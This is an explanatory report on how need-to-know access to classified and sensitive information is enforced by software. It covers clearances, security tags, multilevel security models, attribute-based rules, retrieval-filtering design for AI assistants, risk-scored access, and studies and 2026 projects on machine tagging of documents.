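# Risks of letting automated and learned systems decide who needs to know

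## What is need-to-know, and how do computers enforce it?

Need-to-know is the principle that people may see a piece of sensitive information only if an authorised task requires it, however senior or trustworthy they are. Governments, armed forces and intelligence services apply it to state secrets, and companies apply it to information such as personnel records and merger plans. Its purpose is to limit damage, because a spy, a careless employee or a thief with a stolen password can expose only what one person could access.

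People long enforced need-to-know by hand, with locked cabinets, distribution lists and security officers who knew the staff. Software now does much of this work. It compares a machine-readable marking on each piece of data with recorded facts about the user, then shows or withholds the data. Many organisations have also added AI assistants, which search stored documents for a user and write an answer from what they find. Every such decision can go wrong in two ways. A *wrongful release* shows someone information that the system should withhold, and a *wrongful denial* withholds information that the person should have. The crudest way to reduce one error is to tighten or loosen access for everyone, which increases the other.

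### Clearance and need-to-know

The United States is the easiest case to follow because it publishes its secrecy rules in detail. Lauren Harper notes in *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026) that these rules rest almost entirely on presidential orders. The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which an act of Congress covers. The central order is Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in December 2009. Under it, a person may see classified information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need to know the information.

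The finding of eligibility is the *clearance*, a standing judgement that an agency can trust someone with information up to a given level, such as SECRET. Need-to-know is a further determination, which the order defines as a finding, made inside the executive branch, that a prospective recipient "requires access to specific classified information" to carry out or help with lawful and authorised government work. A clearance can last for years, but need-to-know ties a person to specific information for a particular task, so the reason for access ends when the task does.

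An earlier presidential order, the Federal Register's *Access to Classified Information* (1995), includes a third notion between these two. "Need for access" means that an employee's job requires a particular *level* of information. An analyst may need SECRET access in general and hold the clearance for it, but still lack a need to know for almost every SECRET document. The order also leaves the need-to-know decision to an authorised holder of the information. In practice that may be the colleague with the file, who can ask what the request is for.

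Under the rules that implement the 2009 order, agency heads, through people they designate, identify the missions and staff that require access, based on the agency's functions and the staff's duties (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022). Sometimes somebody still sees a reason to withhold information from a person who meets all three conditions. If the agencies cannot settle the disagreement, it goes to the director of the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the classification system, or to the Director of National Intelligence. Either way, an identifiable person makes the determination, and other people can dispute it.

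Withholding too much is also a failure under these rules. The 2009 order requires agencies to make classified information as accessible as possible to people who meet the conditions. In an emergency with an imminent threat to life, an agency head may disclose classified information to people who do not meet those conditions. The Code of Federal Regulations limits such a disclosure to the minimum needed for its purpose. The agency must then tell the originator what it released and to whom, within 72 hours if the emergency allows and within 30 days in any case.

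If a treaty or agreement requires it, the United States must get an allied government's consent before passing information from that government to a third country. The recipient's clearance and need to know do not replace that consent.

Companies face the same problem, mostly without clearances. A payroll clerk needs to see salaries but not medical records, and an occupational health nurse needs the reverse. Only the people working on a planned merger should know about it. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) describes a more unusual commercial case, the "Chinese Wall" policy for consulting firms. A new consultant may open any client's files. After opening one bank's files, the consultant can no longer open any other bank's, but may still choose any one oil company. A fixed list of permissions can't express this policy, because what a person may read depends on what that person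 has already read.

### Tags and multilevel security

A computer cannot easily judge whether a task requires a document, but it can compare markings. Most of the technology in this field turns the judgement into a comparison.

A *tag* is a machine-readable marking on data that gives its level, its compartments and its permitted readers. A *compartment* is a named subset of secret information that needs separate permission, such as everything from one particular source. *Marking Classified Information*, a job aid from CDSE, the US Defense Department's training centre for security staff, gives the example SECRET//REL USA, GBR. The first word is the level. The part after the double slash controls distribution, and here it gives the document's *releasability*, meaning that it can be released to the United States and Britain.

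A small example makes the rules easier to follow. Two allied nations, A and B, are running a convoy together. Analyst U1 works for nation A and analyst U2 for nation B. Both hold SECRET clearance, both work on the convoy, and neither belongs to any compartment. Four documents about the convoy sit in a common store:

- D1 is SECRET and releasable to A and B.
- D2 is SECRET and for nation A only.
- D3 is TOP SECRET and in compartment K.
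- D4 is a relevant report from nation B that has no machine-readable tag.

If we leave nations aside, one tag *dominates* another when its level is at least as high and its compartments include all of the other's. In symbols, (L₁, C₁) dominates (L₂, C₂) when L₁ ≥ L₂ and C₁ ⊇ C₂. For example, TOP SECRET with compartment K dominates SECRET with compartment K, but TOP SECRET with compartment K and SECRET with a different compartment M are incomparable, meaning neither dominates the other. The salary and medical files in Sandhu's example of a personnel database are also incomparable (Sandhu calls compartments "categories"). Each analyst has the tag SECRET with no compartments, which dominates the level and compartments of D1 and D2. It does not dominate those of D3, which has a higher level and a compartment the analysts lack.

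*Multilevel security* (MLS) is a design in which one system holds data of several levels and enforces fixed rules on reading and writing between them. The best-known rules go back to Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, a report from the US research organisation MITRE that gave a general model of a computer system with precise notions of "security" and "compromise". Many variants followed. In the pared-down version that Sandhu gives, each running program carries a tag, and two rules apply:

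- No reading up: a program may read a document only if the program's tag dominates the document's.
- No writing down: a program may write to a document only if the document's tag dominates the program's.

The reason for the ban on reading up is obvious, but the ban on writing down is harder to understand, since people with SECRET clearance routinely write unclassified letters. Sandhu explains it with an example. Tom lets Dick read a private file, but not Harry. Dick is honest, but he uses a text editor that Harry has programmed to copy any file it opens and give Harry permission to read the copy. When Dick opens Tom's file, Harry gets a copy he can read, even though nobody has violated the permissions Tom set.

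Now suppose that Tom and Dick work at SECRET and Harry has no clearance. When Dick opens the file, the editor runs at SECRET, so it cannot write to any lower level. Its copy of the file is therefore SECRET, and Harry cannot read it. This works without anyone inspecting the editor's code. The rule restrains programs because they may do things their users do not know about. Human users are exempt because they are trusted under the model to keep secrets. Dick can still write an unclassified letter by logging in at the unclassified level.

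This guarantee is strong but has large gaps. If Harry also holds SECRET clearance, the rules do not stop the theft, because they block only flows between different tags. Need-to-know is largely about people in Harry's position, who have the same clearance as everyone else but no reason to see this file. Compartments help, but the number of possible tags grows fast. Four levels and eight compartments allow 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024 tags, and Sandhu cites a lattice modelled on common military practice that used 21 of them. A compartment for every task and document would be unmanageable.

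The rules also don't cover every way of passing information. A SECRET program can signal to an unclassified one by seizing and releasing large amounts of memory in a pattern that the unclassified program detects. Sandhu puts the capacity of such *covert channels* at up to several million bits per second where nobody has tried to limit them. McLean (1987) raised another problem, which is who may change a tag. He described an imaginary computer called System Z, which responds to any request by lowering every tag to the bottom level and then granting access. No program ever reads above its own tag, so System Z meets the model's definition of a secure system. Some defenders replied that the model implicitly forbids changing tags. McLean pointed out that it contains no such ban, and that one of the rules for applying it to the Multics operating system allows tags to be changed. A system that never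 allowed changes would be too rigid to use, so comparing tags protects information only if the system also controls who can set them.

### Combining data, and guarding the gate

Suppose U1 writes a briefing that draws on both D1 and D2. What tag should it carry? The answer is the *join* of the two source tags: the lowest tag that dominates both. For levels that means the higher one, and for compartments it means everything in either set. Releasability runs the other way, because a shorter list of countries is a tighter restriction, so the join keeps only the countries that appear on both lists:

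(L₁, C₁, R₁) ⊕ (L₂, C₂, R₂) = (max(L₁, L₂), C₁ ∪ C₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

A briefing that combines D1 and D2 is SECRET, has no compartments, and is restricted to nation A. U2 may not read it, although U2 may read one of its two sources. If a sentence from D3 is added, the briefing becomes TOP SECRET in compartment K, and U1 may not read it either.

US practice works the same way. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, each portion of a document, usually a paragraph, carries its own marking, and the whole document takes the highest level of any portion. A new document that draws on several sources also takes the longest secrecy period among them. If one portion bars all foreign readers, that restriction overrides any list of permitted countries in the overall marking. Most tags in the American system are derived from earlier ones in this way, so an error in an original tag can spread to many documents.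 Harper gives the last government-wide figures, for 2017, as 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones, or more than 800 to one. This ratio is rough, because the agencies' data was so poor and inconsistent that the Information Security Oversight Office has published no such counts since.

The word "lowest" in the definition of the join matters because a higher tag would also protect the secret, but would wrongly deny access to some users. The regulations allow this for database queries, where the level of the result depends on what the user asked for. If the system cannot work out the right marking, the result takes the highest level of anything in the database and carries a warning not to use it as a basis for marking other documents.

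All these rules need a mechanism to enforce them. In a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described the *reference monitor*, the part of a system that checks each attempt by a program to reach data. The system must invoke the monitor for every access, the monitor must be tamper-proof, and it must be small enough for people to examine in full and convince themselves that it is correct. A nightly backup job that copies D2 into an open folder violates the first requirement, however good the monitor is. The third has been the hardest to meet, which helps explain the mixed record of multilevel systems. If a monitor meets all three, everything outside it, including Harry's text editor, can be large and untrustworthy without weakening enforcement.

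### Access by attributes

*Attribute-based access control* (ABAC) allows a finer description of a person's work than levels and compartments do. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Ferraiolo, Kuhn and colleagues, 2014), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the usual definition. An ABAC system decides on a request by checking attributes of the user, the data, the operation and sometimes the circumstances against a written policy.

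An *enforcement point* sits between the user and the data and intercepts each request. It passes the request to a *decision point*, which looks up the attributes, evaluates the rule and returns "permit" or "deny". The enforcement point then opens the document or refuses. Together, the two act as a reference monitor if they meet its three requirements. Keeping them separate lets an organisation change its policy in one place without rewriting every application. NIST has built a working example with this separation, together with commercial vendors.

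For the convoy, a rule might read:

> Permit user *u* to read document *d* if
> (1) the clearance of *u* is at least the level of *d*; and
> (2) *u* belongs to every compartment of *d*; and
> (3) the nation of *u* is on the release list of *d*; and
> (4) *u* is on the roster for the task that *d* concerns; and
> (5) the request comes from an approved device.
> If any condition fails, or any attribute is missing, deny.

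When U2 asks for D2, the decision point finds a SECRET clearance, a SECRET document and no compartments, so conditions 1 and 2 hold. Condition 3 fails, because the release list contains only nation A, and the enforcement point refuses. Assuming that both analysts are using approved devices, the full results are:

| Document | U1 (nation A) | U2 (nation B) |
|---|---|---|
| D1: SECRET, releasable to A and B | May read | May read |
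| D2: SECRET, nation A only | May read | Refused: B is not on the release list |
| D3: TOP SECRET, compartment K | Refused: clearance too low, not in K | Refused: clearance too low, not in K |
| D4: from nation B, no tag | Refused: no attributes to compare | Refused: no attributes to compare |

In the last row, the system denies U2 access to D4, even though U2's own nation wrote it and U2's job is the convoy. U1 plausibly needs the report as well, but whether U1 may have it depends on nation B's consent, which the missing tag would have recorded. The result comes entirely from the default in the rule's final line. If that default were "permit", both analysts would get D4, along with every other document in the store that somebody forgot to tag.

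Need-to-know enters the rule only through condition 4. The legal standard is whether a person requires specific information for a task, whereas the rule checks whether the person's name is on a roster. The two often agree, but they differ when an analyst moved to another desk last week and nobody updated the list, or when a radar operator outside the convoy team is the one person who could make sense of a paragraph in D1. A better roster reduces these mismatches, but eliminating them requires someone or something to look at the document and the task together, a judgement that a fixed rule leaves out.

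Another limit is that the rule governs only reading. The five conditions don't prevent U1 from opening D2, pasting a paragraph into a new document and tagging that document releasable to both nations. An ABAC policy can include conditions on writing, but someone has to add them, whereas Bell-LaPadula's ban on writing down applies to every program from the start.

### Protection that stays with the data

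Older arrangements protect the network that holds the data. A SECRET network admits only people with SECRET clearance, and anyone admitted can open many of the documents on it. To share a document with an ally, staff move it across a guarded gateway to another network, where the first network's protections no longer apply.

*Data-centric security* attaches the protection to each piece of data instead. In a typical design, the author's software encrypts D2 and adds a digital signature that covers both the text and the tag, so altering either one invalidates the signature. A separate service holds the key. When U1 opens D2, U1's software requests the key, a decision point evaluates a rule like the one above, and the service releases the key if the result is "permit". Without the key, U2 cannot read D2 even with a complete copy of the encrypted file. D1 and D2 can therefore be kept in one store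 that both nations use, which is much of the appeal for an alliance.

The encryption protects a file only until somebody opens it. Once U1 opens D2, the machine holds readable text that U1 or any program running there can copy. Withdrawing U1's permission blocks later requests for the key, but it cannot take back what U1 has already read. The encryption also follows the tag even when the tag is wrong. If D2's author had added nation B to the release list by mistake, the service would give U2 the key, and the signature would still be valid because nobody had altered the list since it was signed.

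### Search by an AI assistant

Every request so far has named a document, but an analyst more often has a question and does not know which document holds the answer. An *assistant* is a language model that searches stored data for a user and uses what it finds to answer or act. Most assistants use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which software fetches passages from a store and gives them to a language model to use in its answer. Suppose U2 asks, "What threatens the convoy on Thursday?" The process runs as follows.

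1. *Split.* Before anyone asks anything, software cuts each document into passages, often a few hundred words long. Each passage has to carry a tag. It can inherit the tag of the whole document, or take the marking of its own paragraph, and a passage that straddles two paragraphs needs the join of both.

2. *Embed.* A trained model turns each passage into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The system stores these in an index.

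3. *Search.* The same model turns U2's question into a vector *q*. The system then looks for the passages *p* whose vectors point in the most similar direction, commonly by computing the cosine of the angle between them, *q·p* / (|*q*||*p*|). A passage about mines in the strait can score highly without containing the word "threatens".

4. *Filter by permission.* The system compares the tag of each passage with U2's attributes and drops whatever U2 may not read. Passages from D1 survive. Those from D2 and D3 go, and under the default above so do those from D4.

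5. *Generate.* Software places the surviving passages and the question together in the language model's input, and the model writes an answer.

It matters when the system filters. If it first picks the five closest passages and then filters, and four of the five come from D2 and D3, U2 gets only one passage, even if three more from D1 ranked sixth, seventh and eighth. Filtering before the search avoids this. Filtering after generation is much worse, because the model has already read text that U2 is not allowed to see and may paraphrase it in the answer.

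The filter should use the user's attributes rather than the assistant's. The index usually covers the whole store, so the software behind the assistant can reach all four documents. Sandhu distinguishes users from the programs that run for them. The assistant is such a program, and while it runs for U2, its tag should never exceed U2's. If the filter checks the assistant's own account instead, it passes everything that account can open.

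The filter is an ordinary rule that a person can read and test. The embedding model and the language model are *learned components*, parts whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. They determine which permitted passages rank high enough to reach the language model and how they are used in the answer. The answer is a new document and needs its own tag. If U1 asks the same question and the model receives passages from D1 and D2, the join makes the answer SECRET and for nation A only, so U1 may not forward it to U2, even if every sentence in it comes from D1.

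## Why are access decisions being given to software, and where does AI come in?

The case for giving access decisions to software began with a complaint that people withhold too much. The 9/11 Commission, the panel that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, described three ways information had failed to reach people who could have used it. The US National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, held material that would have helped to identify the hijacker Nawaf al Hazmi in January 2000. Other agencies could have requested it, but none did. Sometimes an agency distributed information, but only inside a compartmented channel. In other cases, someone asked for information, but the rules forbade sharing it.

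The Commission blamed the need-to-know system. It requires people to show that they need information before they receive it, which assumes that someone can tell in advance who will need it. Officials also had an incentive to withhold information, because they risked prosecution or discipline for sharing too much but faced no penalty for sharing too little.

As a remedy, the Commission proposed that agencies first write each report in its most shareable form, without the sources and methods behind it. A user who wanted more could query the network, which would grant or refuse access under set rules and keep a record. Controls would apply to the data rather than to the whole network, much as in data-centric security. The Commission did not propose that a machine should judge anyone's need. Faster permission would not have helped with the al Hazmi material, because there was no request to approve.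 Analysts needed a search that could find documents they did not know existed, which an assistant offers. Wider access also increases the risk of leaks, as the Air National Guardsman Jack Teixeira showed by posting secret documents online.

### Volume, speed and cost

A second reason is the number of decisions. US agencies reported 49 million derivative classification decisions for 2017, or about 134,000 a day. In November 2026 the Pentagon rolled out a new system to handle its growing volume of classified material, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026). In a memo the month before, the Pentagon blamed outdated classification and declassification procedures for "dysfunction" that endangers its mission, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026).

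Armed forces also want speed. The Department of the Air Force's AI strategy (2026) argues that threats are now too fast and too numerous for people to manage alone. The passage concerns combat rather than secrecy, but crews in combat also need information released to them quickly. If a crew has ten minutes to react to a missile launcher, information that takes an hour to approve for release arrives too late.

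Running a separate network for each level is also expensive, because every network needs its own computers and support staff, plus guarded gateways to the others. Alliances make the problem worse, because five nations can form 26 groups of two or more, and each group could in principle need its own network. An alliance that builds only a few networks must put each document on one with too many readers or too few. *The Intelligence Community*, a 1993 report from the National Performance Review, a US government reform programme, criticised running multiple dissemination systems as "duplicative and very costly". Those systems belonged to different agencies and disciplines, however, so the report is only indirect evidence about the cost of separating levels.

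These are reasons for using software, but not necessarily AI. An ABAC rule can compare attributes in a fraction of a second, millions of times a day. A learned component becomes attractive when the rule has nothing to compare, for instance because a document has no tag or no roster records the task. It also helps when an analyst has a question but cannot name the document they need.

### Computing the risk

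Before language models were available, researchers tried to make the fixed rule more flexible by calculating the risk of each request. In *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, a 2007 report by IBM and the US Defense Department, Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues observe that every access decision is a guess about what somebody will do later. Clearance does not remove the uncertainty, and they note that people with high clearances are behind most leaks of classified information. When a rule is too strict, staff arrange exceptions outside it, and nobody adds up the risk of those exceptions.

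Their alternative is a form of *risk-adaptive access control*, in which the system estimates the expected damage from each request:

risk = (probability of damage) × (value of damage)

The system allows access if the result is below the *soft boundary* and denies it if the result is above the *hard boundary*. In between, it allows access with precautions, such as closer auditing, and charges the amount above the soft boundary to the user's personal *risk budget*. Managers can move the boundaries, for example to permit more sharing in a crisis.

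Cheng and colleagues give a worked example in which users and documents have levels from 1 to 10, and each step up multiplies a document's value by ten. For a user at level *s* and a document at level *o*, they compute a "temptation index" *T*, and from that the probability *P*₁ that the user gives in and leaks the document:

*T* = 10^(*o* − *s*) / (11 − *o*)

*P*₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − *T*))

Suppose an organisation sets the soft boundary at 10,000 units of damage and the hard boundary at 1,000,000. If temptation is the only danger, a user at level 5 gets these results:

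| Document level | Value | Probability of a leak | Expected damage | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.056 | 5,600 | Allow |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.269 | 269,000 | Allow with precautions and a charge |
| 7 | 10,000,000 | Almost 1 | 10,000,000 | Deny |

Under the Bell-LaPadula rules, the user would not be able to read the level-6 document because it is above their clearance. Here the user may read it, but doing so uses 259,000 units of their budget. Someone with a budget of 600,000 units could read at most two such documents.

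Need-to-know enters through a second probability, *P*₂, which is the chance that the user lets the information slip by accident, minus the chance that the organisation will accept from someone with that user's need. The combined probability is *P*₁ + *P*₂ − *P*₁*P*₂. If our user has a strong need for the level-5 document, so that *P*₂ is only 0.01, the expected damage is about 6,500 and the system allows access freely. If the need is marginal and *P*₂ is 0.08, the expected damage rises to about 13,100, which is above the soft boundary. Two people with the same clearance can therefore get different results. But someone must assign each user a number between 0 and 1 for their need in each compartment, and the report offers no method for choosing it.

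The probabilities are also weak. The example's formula never yields a value below 0.047, which would mean that even the most trusted user leaks about one in every 21 of the least sensitive documents. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities are guesses, and require only that a higher index gives a higher probability. That is enough to rank requests by temptation, but not to determine whether a request falls below a boundary measured in units of damage.

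The calculation also includes the expected damage from a wrongful release but not the harm of a wrongful denial. That harm is taken into account only if the user thinks the document is worth part of the risk budget. Cheng and colleagues describe a hedge fund manager who sometimes needs detailed information on one stock before making a large bet. The firm does not want to give the manager access to its files on every stock, so it grants a risk budget and later compares the manager's results with the risk used. In effect, the person asking for the information judges the need, a decision previously left to the person holding the file.

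A spy would get a budget too. *Risk-based access control systems built on fuzzy inferences*, a later paper on the same approach, objects that malicious users may do damage before any precaution takes effect, and that estimating the risk may take too long in a large system. Cheng and colleagues did limit the scheme. In IBM's prototype, only human users could exceed their tags, while untrusted programs still had to obey the bans on reading up and writing down. For documents at or beyond the top of the scale, where *T* grows without limit, Cheng and colleagues wrote that access decisions "should not be made by machines".

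### Five places for a learned component

People chose the formula in Fuzzy MLS, and anyone can recompute its results by hand. Cheng and colleagues suggested that a system might learn to estimate risk better over time if someone developed suitable models. Organisations can now use learned components in five ways, including to score the risk of requests, and each gives software a different part of the need-to-know judgement.

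The earliest is tagging, in which a model reads a new document and proposes its level, compartments and release list, and perhaps the task it concerns. The model then judges, in place of a person, how much harm disclosure would do and which group of people the document is for. If a model tags D1, the shared report on the convoy, as routine port traffic, the access rule will check the wrong roster for U1 and U2 and refuse them both until somebody corrects the tag. Only testing can establish how often a model makes such mistakes.

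A model can also write the access policy, or translate it from ordinary language into a rule that a computer can apply. An officer might type that crews supporting the convoy may see threat reports until Friday. If the officer doesn't specify whether "supporting" includes the tanker crew that refuels the escorts, the model's translation will settle it. The model is then making the general decision about which tasks justify which information. An error in the rule affects every request it covers, but the officer can read the rule and test it on old requests before it takes effect.

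Scoring a request comes closest to the legal determination, because the model estimates whether this person needs this document now. A roster check refuses the radar operator who could make sense of a paragraph in D1, whereas a model might detect the connection and recommend access. But a model trained on past approvals learns whom officials approved, and they may not be the people who needed the information. If radar operators have never received such reports, the model may give them low scores for that reason and preserve the habit that the 9/11 Commission criticised.

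When someone asks an AI assistant a question, a learned component usually chooses which of the passages they are permitted to see should be retrieved. It takes over the judgement of what that person needs to answer the question. A colleague with the file might point out other relevant material, but a user of the assistant doesn't know which passages ranked too low to be retrieved, so they can't ask for them.

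A fixed rule can decide what a user may see by filtering passages by their tags before the model receives them. The model makes that decision if the designer gives it every passage and instructs it to withhold what the user may not see. In GovConWire's *Why Multi-Level Security Is Critical in the Air Force's Push*, Ron Wilcom of the contractor Clarity Business Solutions recommends a single index with strong filtering by attributes over separate stores of data, which can lose context and are complex to run. His approach leaves the decision to a fixed rule.

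The last place AI comes in is writing the answer, where the model determines how much of each source the reader gets. A human briefer makes the same judgement when telling a pilot that a strait is mined without saying which agent reported it. The Commission's proposal for shareable reports depends on this judgement. If U1 asks an assistant for a version of D2 that nation B may read, the model has to separate the facts nation B needs from the details that would expose a source. Unless a person reviews the result before it goes out, the model has made a release decision.

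### Systems in use and systems announced

The US armed forces already use AI assistants widely. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that on 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added an OpenAI product to its list of AI tools for unclassified work after months of security testing. The product and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on the department's AI portal, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The department also uses models for classified work, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September it was preparing to move all of that work off Anthropic's models by October. These uses don't mean that a model decides who may see what, since an analyst who pastes a document into an assistant has already passed the access check.

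AI for classification is at an earlier stage. In October 2026, DefenseScoop reported on a pilot programme that will use AI to manage the Pentagon's classification processes and its handling of sensitive information. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's shared computing, lists data tagging and classification standards among the goals of its data strategy for fiscal years 2025 to 2027.

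The Air Force's automated multilevel security is mostly a plan. In the AI strategy it cleared for publication in April 2026, the Air Force promises a data layer "accessible across all security levels" but leaves the details to a forthcoming implementation plan. The term "multi-level security" comes from a spokesperson, not the strategy. GovCIO Media & Research's *Air Force Pushes 'AI-First' Strategy* quotes the spokesperson as saying that models built at lower classification levels can move securely to higher networks, which the Bell-LaPadula rules permit. The article also describes an aim of pushing insights from the highest levels of intelligence down to troops in real time. The rules ban writing information to a lower level, so a person or system must decide that the content of each such transfer may be released.

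GovConWire, a trade outlet for government contractors, reported in July 2026 that General Dynamics Information Technology had won a $120 million Air Force task order for an AI-powered system to secure information at all classification levels. The company is to install it at 187 bases. We can't tell much from the award about how well the system will work or which access decisions, if any, its AI will make.

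The strategy also changes how the Air Force will judge such systems. Its data and AI board is to move from managing risk to "aggressive barrier removal", and testers are to gather enough evidence for a quick decision to deploy rather than complete an exhaustive checklist. A separate Pentagon board can waive requirements that do not come from statute. A department cannot by itself waive the presidential orders behind most US secrecy rules, but it can more easily set aside its own testing requirements. People could therefore start relying on an access system with less evidence about wrongful releases and denials.

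The Pentagon has also set a deadline for *zero trust*, the principle that a system should verify every user and device that requests access, even from inside its own network. *USMC's Jeffrey Hurley Targets FY 2027 Zero Trust Mandate* (Host, 2026) reports that the deadline is fiscal year 2027, which ends in September 2027, and that the Marine Corps wants to exceed the requirement. Zero trust, like ABAC, depends on reliable facts about users. Yet in November 2026 DISA was still looking for a company to prototype a department-wide identity and access system, which it calls the "critical first layer" of its zero-trust design, according to *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* (Mitchell, 2026). That month, DISA's director, Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, warned that the department could not move fast enough without a standard architecture, according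 to *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era* (Jon Harper, 2026).

Civilian agencies' plans also have gaps. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that 17 of 22 agencies had not fully addressed selected federal guidance in their zero-trust planning by August 2026. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) assesses the agencies' plans rather than how well their defences work, so an agency with an incomplete plan may still be making progress.

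Zero trust does not guarantee that access rules will hold. In November 2026, *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (Stone and Satter, 2026) reported an intrusion that could put tactical, personnel and logistics data at risk. The Air Force had built the platform on a zero-trust design. One source cited in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* (Bernstein, 2026) said the intruders used a software vulnerability to reach the control plane, the part of a cloud platform that administers the rest. The Pentagon has not officially confirmed the attack. If the source is right, the intruders may have been able to change permissions instead of having to satisfy them, the weakness McLean's System Z illustrated.

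The main federal guidance on using AI with secrets is Notice 2026-01, which the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) issued on 30 March 2026. ISOO (2026) states that all existing safeguarding and access requirements apply to AI systems. Staff may not enter classified information into a system that connects to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control or to an environment not accredited for such material. The ban also covers controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which the government must still protect. ISOO also advises agencies to consult their technology, security and classification staff before allowing either kind of information on an AI system.

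The notice addresses where information may go, but not whether a machine may determine that someone needs to know it. It distinguishes "open" systems, which adapt to new inputs, from "closed" ones, which stay the same until somebody modifies them. It gives a pre-trained model without updates as an example of a closed system, and describes the output of closed systems as consistent for identical inputs. But many language models generate text partly at random, so even a model that never changes can give different answers to the same request.

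The older rules do not settle whether software may decide who needs to know, either. The 2009 order's definition of need-to-know does not require a human to make the determination, and the 1995 order refers only to an authorised holder. A fixed rule that checks a roster can fit both orders, because it applies a choice that someone made when drawing up the roster. When a model scores a request, it is possible that no one has considered whether the requester needs the document. The notice leaves open whether an authorised holder may delegate that determination to software.

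## How accurately do machines tag data and judge who may see it?

Whether an authorised holder should let software decide who may see a document depends largely on how often software and people each get that decision wrong. A decision can be wrong because the tag misdescribes the document, in which case even a perfect rule gives the wrong answer, or because the person's need to know is misjudged even though the tag is right.

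### How often people mark documents wrongly

The clearest recent figures on human marking concern controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Pentagon staff must put a block on the first page of every such document. The block serves as a tag, listing the type of information, the office that produced it and any limit on who may receive it.

*DoD Policy and Training on Dissemination Controls for Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2026), an advisory from the Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Office of Inspector General, gives two very different estimates of how often staff leave the block out. The department's component organisations reported that 9% of more than 48,000 documents from 2023 had no block, and 11% of 26,000 from 2024. The watchdog's auditors examined 300 documents in 2023 and found that 48% had none. Neither estimate is sound for the whole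 department, because the components assessed their own documents and the auditors did not draw a statistical sample.

The watchdog also reviewed more than 100 sensitive documents from four earlier evaluations of military aid to Ukraine. They included 40 types of document from one originator, all supporting the same operation. Of these, 28 had no block or carried "For Official Use Only", a marking the Pentagon has since replaced. The other 12 all restricted who could receive them, and 8 of those limited distribution to federal employees, or to federal employees and contractors. Both markings are defined to cover only the executive branch and its contractors, so they exclude Congress.

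Staff had some excuse for this. One training aid on the department's website suggested that the two markings allowed sharing with Congress, while another page defined them in a way that ruled it out. Leaving the restriction line blank makes a document available to anyone with a lawful government purpose, but the department counted a blank line as a marking error. This gave staff a reason to pick a restriction even when a document didn't need one.

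These figures count missing or incomplete blocks, not how often staff choose the wrong level for a secret document. Those mistakes are harder to measure because someone must first establish the right level, and the evidence on them is weaker. In August 2026, according to DefenseScoop, officials asked industry for a better way to manage classification and complained of high error rates and frequent over-classification under the existing manual process. But they were arguing for a replacement, and DefenseScoop's account includes no rate.

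The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Implementation and Oversight of the Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023), the source of the 48% figure, attributed the omissions to the lack of any way to check markings. The auditors warned that bad markings increase the risk of both unauthorised disclosure and needless restriction. They recommended software that fills in the required markings from criteria the author selects, which needs no learned component. A form that won't save a document without a block would eliminate the most common error in these figures, although it couldn't check whether the author had picked the right restriction.

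### Machine tagging

Learned components might help with that choice. In 2016, Renato Rocha Souza and colleagues trained classifiers on nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s. The classifiers looked for features that make a cable more likely to be classified, such as a connection to military operations or international negotiations. They identified 90% of the classified cables, with a false-positive rate below 11%.

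The researchers scored the software in that test against the markings that officials had originally chosen. When they examined the errors, they found many cables that officials appeared to have over-classified or under-classified. The software may therefore have been right in some cases counted as errors, and it may have repeated an official's mistake in some cases counted as correct. The State Department later ran a pilot with the same limitation, in which a model learned from reviewers' past decisions on declassifying old cables. A high score in the pilot shows that the model agrees with the reviewers, which is useful for reducing their workload but doesn't establish that they were right.

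Reading a tag already on the page should be easier. In *A Database-Independent LLM Framework for Real-Time Authorization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a 2026 workshop paper, Yesil, Gultekin and colleagues tested this on 167 public posters from six Belgian research organisations. They added markings such as "confidential" and "private" to many of the posters, as text, as an image of a badge, or as both. One model then extracted each poster's owner and marking from the text, and a related model did the same from the images. When a user asks a question, the system retrieves the five closest passages and works out the user's organisation from their email address. A language model with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training) then decides whether the user may see each source.

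The text component was right 92% of the time and the image component 78%, and together they reached 93%. If each poster counts once, the combination got about two more posters right than text alone, which is too few to show that combining them helps. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the overall score runs from about 88% to 96%. Yesil and colleagues did not separate the two kinds of error, so the remaining 7% could be wrongful releases, wrongful denials or both. The evaluation checked how well the system recovered markings and owners, so it tested the system's ability to read posters more than its ability to judge who may see them. The weaker result on images still matters for old paper records, where a stamp may be the only marking. The Pentagon has a backlog of about 140 million such pages.

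The Pentagon's own project is much more ambitious than any of these tests. The pilot that DefenseScoop reported in October 2026 uses the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), which the Air Force developed. Federal News Network filed its report on the November rollout under the same name. In an October memo, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small deployment within six months. If it succeeds, ACME is to become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all of the department's original classification decisions, which only specially designated officials have been able to make.

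That phrase could describe either a place where officials record their decisions or a system that makes them. In both cases, errors would spread to derivative decisions. An error in a single reference would also be easier to correct at the source, though not in documents that had already copied it.

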